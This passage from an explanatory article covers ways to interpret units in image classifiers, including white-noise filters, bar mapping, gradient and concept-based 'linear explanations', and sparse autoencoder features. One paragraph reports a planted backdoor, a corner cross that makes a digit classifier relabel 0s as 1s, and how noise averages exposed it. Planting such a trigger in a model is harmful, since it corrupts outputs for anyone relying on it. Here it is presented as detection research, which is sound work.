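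Even so, it weakens the inference that a unit with a small filter detects some meaningful part. Luther and Seung could be right that many units at α = 2 are selective for small regions even if those regions have nothing to do with pen strokes.

One way to test this is to train the network at α = 2 on Gaussian images that have the same mean and covariance as the digits but contain no pen strokes. If the filters still looked like strokes, the correlations between pairs of pixels would be enough to produce them. Otherwise, the stroke-like shapes would have to depend on some other property of handwriting.

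## Does the method work in deep networks, and what are the alternatives?

Regression on pixels works for units close to the input of a deep network, but much less well for units in later layers. In Luther and Seung's network, only one nonlinear step separates the pixels from the responses. Image classifiers can have more than a hundred layers, and a unit in a later layer may respond to a texture or an object wherever it appears in the picture.

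### What changes with depth

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Most layers then apply ReLU, which sets negative results to zero, and some also apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood. Both steps can prevent a linear filter from showing what a unit responds to.

Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives an example of the first from AlexNet, the network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Two first-layer units prefer edges of opposite contrast, and a second-layer unit adds up what they pass on. An image and its reversed-contrast version then produce almost the same result. In the simplest case the two first-layer units have weights w and −w, and their sum is

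max(0, w·x) + max(0, −w·x) = |w·x|

This response is the same for x and −x, so with white noise the filter is zero, as it is for Luther and Seung's units at α = 2.

Max-pooling makes a unit tolerant to position, which blurs its filter. Take a detector for a thin bright line, with weights (−½, 1, −½) on three neighbouring pixels. A pooling unit passes on the largest response from three copies of this detector, each shifted by one pixel, so it covers five pixels in all. For Gaussian white noise the filter is the average gradient, and the gradient at any one image is the weights of whichever copy has the largest response. That is the middle copy for 38% of images and each of the others for 31%, so the filter is

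(−0.15, 0.12, 0.08, 0.12, −0.15)

The unit responds only half as strongly to a bar three pixels wide as to a single thin line, even though this filter looks like a detector for such a bar. The filter fades as the number of copies grows. If many copies have the largest response equally often, almost every pixel is the centre of one copy and the flank of two others, so its contributions, 1 − ½ − ½, add up to zero.

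The number of inputs also grows. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 inputs, compared with 400 for a cropped digit, and C has about 23 billion entries. If we fit the filter to 50,000 photographs, at least two-thirds of C's eigenvalues are zero, and ridge regression returns zero along those eigenvectors whatever the unit does. We can avoid building C by writing the same filter as

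s = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nρI)⁻¹y

where the rows of X are the n images and y lists the unit's responses to them. This requires only the dot products between images, but it can't supply the missing information. Units in early layers largely escape the problem because each depends on a small patch. AlexNet's first-layer units connect to 11×11 pixels in three colours, or 363 inputs, which is fewer than in the digit network.

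White noise removes the need to estimate C, but not the need for many images. Suppose the image has d pixels, each with variance 1, and the best filter explains a share R² of the variance in the response, Var(y). The squared length of that filter is R² Var(y). Averaging over N images adds a random error whose squared length is about d Var(y)/N, so the angle θ between the estimated filter and the true one is roughly given by

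tan θ = √(d/(N R²))

Deeper units tend to have a larger d and a smaller R², and both increase the number of images needed.

### White noise in trained networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million random images to convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used spike-triggered averaging to estimate filters for units in two layers of the MNIST network and four layers of the CIFAR-10 network, and found oriented edges and similar structure. They report that the filters match the weights the networks learned. The earlier result for Gaussian inputs predicts this match in the first layer, but units in deeper layers have no weights on the pixels to compare their filters with.

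Some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave dead filters, so Borji and Lin replaced ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped curve that lets negative values through. This gives every unit a response to average, but the filters then describe a modified network. The change also makes the method look better than it is. Symmetric responses like |w·x| are one of the main reasons a deep unit's filter vanishes, and tanh doesn't produce them.

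Borji and Lin also averaged the noise images that each network assigned to the same class. For a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, they didn't look like digits at all. But looking more like digits didn't make the averages better templates. When Borji and Lin assigned each test digit to the average with the largest dot product, the first classifier's averages were right 25.8% of the time and logistic regression's were right 47.6% of the time.

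The approach did badly on networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The best set of templates reached 0.18% accuracy, where chance is 0.1%. Even the network that produced this set assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no template. The test was harsh because the noise images were 32×32 pixels and the networks had been trained on 224×224 images.

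The averages were more useful for finding a planted fault. Borji and Lin added a small cross to the top left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabelled those images as 1s. The trained network classified clean digits almost perfectly, but its noise averages had a strong spot where the cross had been. A linear average suits this task because the cross always appears in the same place with the same contrast.

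Linear structure can disappear by the second layer. Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, trained a two-layer model on 40×40 patches of natural photographs. The model learns to describe each patch with the values of its hidden units and to generate patches from those values. They estimated each unit's filter from its responses to 128,000 white-noise images. First-layer filters were small and oriented, like those of simple cells, but second-layer filters had no noticeable structure.

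Only six second-layer units were active after training, but a linear classifier using their responses could identify which of 15 textures an image showed 88% of the time. A linear classifier using first-layer responses was right 19% of the time, and chance is 7%. Csikor and colleagues had matched the simple statistics of the textures so that no linear function of the pixels could separate them, so no pixel filter could show this selectivity.

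According to the formula for θ, a filter estimated from 128,000 images of 1,600 pixels each would be about 19° from its true direction if it explained 10% of the variance, and it should be easy to see. If it explained only 0.1%, it would be about 74° off and would look like noise. The second-layer units with blank filters therefore probably have a weak linear response to white noise, though not necessarily zero. Spike-triggered covariance did reveal a preference for particular orientations, but it required 100 million images.

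Csikor and colleagues also computed a "projective field" for each unit, which shows how the generated image changes when the unit's value changes. In the first layer, the projective fields were very similar to the filters and less noisy, although each was computed from only 128 generated images. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, a projective field is a pattern rather than a filter. The two are similar here because Csikor and colleagues first whitened the photographs, which removed most of the correlation between pixels. They may differ for raw photographs, and a network that doesn't generate images has no projective fields.

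### Finding the region a unit depends on

A less ambitious goal is to find which part of the image affects a deep unit, rather than what the unit detects there. Fu tried to do this with bars, the stimulus that Hubel and Wiesel used. Fu showed 33,984 black or white bars of various sizes, orientations and positions to each unit in AlexNet and two later classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. For each unit, Fu then summed the bars that produced more than half the unit's maximum response, weighting each bar by the response it produced.

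For comparison, Fu took the 100 photograph patches that excited each unit most and traced the response back to the pixels with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative contributions. To check these reference maps, Fu covered small parts of the photographs with noise and measured how much the response changed. In AlexNet, the two kinds of map agreed almost perfectly.

In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the bar maps and the reference maps had a correlation of 0.81 for regions that raise the response. The agreement got worse in later layers of AlexNet and VGG16, and varied irregularly across the layers of ResNet18. The bars may have been too weak a stimulus. No AlexNet unit responded as strongly to any bar as to its best photograph, and the best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best photographs. Coloured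 bars helped with some units, such as one that responds to magenta spots, but didn't change the overall trend. White noise has no extended shapes, so it may drive such units even less.

### Four methods applied to one unit

Researchers more often study deep units by looking at the images that excite them most, by optimising an image to excite them, or by computing gradients. These methods measure different things from regression, and their results for the same unit can be quite different.

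A hypothetical unit in a late layer of a photograph classifier detects zebras by their stripes, wherever the stripes appear in the image. In a collection of 10,000 photographs, it gives a response of 10 to the 50 that show a zebra, 2 to the 2,000 that show grass, and 0 to the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, no photograph shows both a zebra and grass.

| Method | Question | Work needed | Likely result for this unit |
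|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on pixels | Which weighted sum of pixels best predicts the response? | One pass of the images through the network, then one linear system for all units | Green in the lower half, no stripes |
| Strongest examples | Which images in the collection excite the unit most? | One pass of the images for all units, then labelling | Zebras |
| Optimised image | Which input would raise the response furthest? | Many forward and backward passes per unit | Dense stripes |
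| Gradient at one image | Which small changes to this image would change the response? | One forward and one backward pass per unit and image | Stripe edges on a zebra, green on grass, perhaps nothing elsewhere |

Regression misses the stripes because they fall in different places in each photograph and average out to grey. The 50 photographs that activate the unit most strongly are all of zebras, so they don't reveal its response to grass, even though grass accounts for 89% of its total response. They also don't show which part of a zebra photograph the unit responds to.

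In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect in ResNet-50 is missed by looking only at the photographs that excite it most. They set each unit's response to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that excited a unit most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. These figures probably understate the importance of the most exciting photographs. If a unit is usually somewhat active, setting it to zero changes the network's results even on ordinary photographs, whereas setting it to its mean would barely change them.

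To optimise an image, we start from noise or a photograph and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the unit's response. The result can show a preference that no photograph in the collection isolates, but it may also contain patterns that never occur in photographs. Fu notes that the result depends on the starting image and that the optimisation can get stuck at a local maximum. For the zebra unit, starting from a photograph of a lawn might only intensify the lawn.

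A gradient can show exactly where the stripes are in one zebra photograph, but averaging the gradients over many such photographs cancels the stripes, just as the regression does. Gradients can also be noisy. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures, but Fu warns that it may make the receptive field look too small because it discards the negative contributions.

When the methods disagree, it helps to look at photographs that produce intermediate responses. Here they would show grass, which explains why the filter is green even though the photographs with the strongest responses show zebras.

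### Regression on concepts

Regression can describe the zebra unit perfectly if the regression's inputs are concepts instead of pixels. The response is 10z + 2g, where z is 1 if a photograph shows a zebra and 0 otherwise, and g is defined the same way for grass. Neither concept alone predicts the response perfectly, since the response has a correlation of 0.65 with z and 0.74 with g.

Oikarinen and Weng's "linear explanations" use this idea. The method starts with a table of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. The entries come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. In the SigLIP version, the candidate concepts are the names of the image classes, the labels of an annotated image collection and 6,800 English nouns.

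They then fit a regression to 70% of the images, with a penalty mostly on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This still leaves too many concepts for a readable description, so a second step builds a short list. It repeatedly tests the ten available concepts with the largest coefficients and adds the one that most improves the fit. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another would improve the fit too little. The final regression uses only the chosen concepts and has no penalty.

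To score a description, a different SigLIP model judges which of its concepts are present in the held-out 20% of images. The weighted sum of those judgements is the predicted response, and the score is its correlation with the real one. The averages over units near the end of five networks were:

| Network and training images | Best earlier method | Concepts from labels | Concepts from SigLIP | Square of the SigLIP score |
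|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variance that a description explains once we rescale its predictions. A typical description therefore explains between 5% and 25% of the variance, depending on the network. This is a clear improvement on earlier methods, most of which describe only the strongest responses, but it still leaves most of the variance unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng do not report pixel filters for the same units, so we can't say how much concepts improve on pixels.

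Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's real response with the predicted one and measured how much the network's loss changed. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the mean. For ResNet-50, the SigLIP descriptions averaged 0.073, compared with 0.022 for the best earlier method. The 0.073 is consistent with the correlation of 0.38, although it looks much worse. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the response, the score should be about 1 − √(1 − R²), where R is the correlation. A correlation of 0.38 gives 0.07, and the 0.29 for concepts from labels gives 0.04, which is also what they measured. By the same formula, a score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87.

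Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the scores may be low because the units have no simple description, the descriptions are poor, or the model that judges the images is inaccurate. They think the first reason explains much of the problem.

Some units do have a readable description with more than one part. Unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs. The earlier methods in the comparison identified only the snow.

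Concepts can be correlated, just as pixels can. If snow and skis nearly always appear together, ridge regression would divide the weight between them, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights tends to keep one and drop the other. The resulting short list of concepts may therefore seem more certain than it is. The result also depends on which concepts are available. Without "zebra" among them, the zebra unit might be labeled "savanna".

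SigLIP might also favour descriptions from another SigLIP model. Oikarinen and Weng found that the advantage persisted with a judge from a different family of models. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used people as judges to compare popular methods on two vision models. It found that linear explanations were the best overall, ahead of recent descriptions written by language models. This is not a fully independent test, because the two studies share authors and SigLIP helped choose which images people saw.

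Earlier studies with human raters usually showed them only the images that activated a unit most. For the zebra unit, raters would then accept "animal" as readily as "zebra", because every top image shows an animal. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 measures of a description's quality, and only five passed two basic sanity checks. Correlation was one of the five, but scoring only the strongest examples failed.

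Estimating a correlation from human ratings requires many images because most concepts are rare. A random sample of 100 photographs from the imagined collection would contain no zebra about 61% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled more often the images they expected to affect the correlation most, then reweighted the results to correct for this. This method cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. Individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which would produce far more false sightings than real ones for a concept as rare as zebras. The study therefore also combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule.

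### Language models

The evidence for language models is less direct. Much recent work studies the units of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. Researchers hope that each unit, often called a feature, will correspond to one concept. An autoencoder can have over 100,000 features, too many for people to label by hand. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the most common approach is to collect texts or images that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. If only the strongest examples are collected, the label can miss something else the feature responds to, as the zebra unit also responds to grass.

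*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested how well single features in 36 autoencoders match simple concepts, in this case the letters of the alphabet. The feature chosen for a letter approximately matched it in only 5% of the 936 autoencoder-letter pairs. Choosing the feature with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, also gave 5%.

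This isn't a regression result, and a feature that fails to match any one concept may still have a linear description. For example, neither "zebra" nor "grass" matches the zebra unit, but a sum of the two describes it completely. To test whether a language model's features have linear descriptions, we could label many pieces of text with properties such as first letter, part of speech and topic, regress each feature's activity on those labels, and measure R² on new text. Oikarinen and Weng say that their method applies to sparse autoencoders without modification, though their results are for image networks. They also cite earlier work on ordinary language-model units, in which most written descriptions scored close to 0 when researchers used them to replace the units' responses on randomly chosen text.
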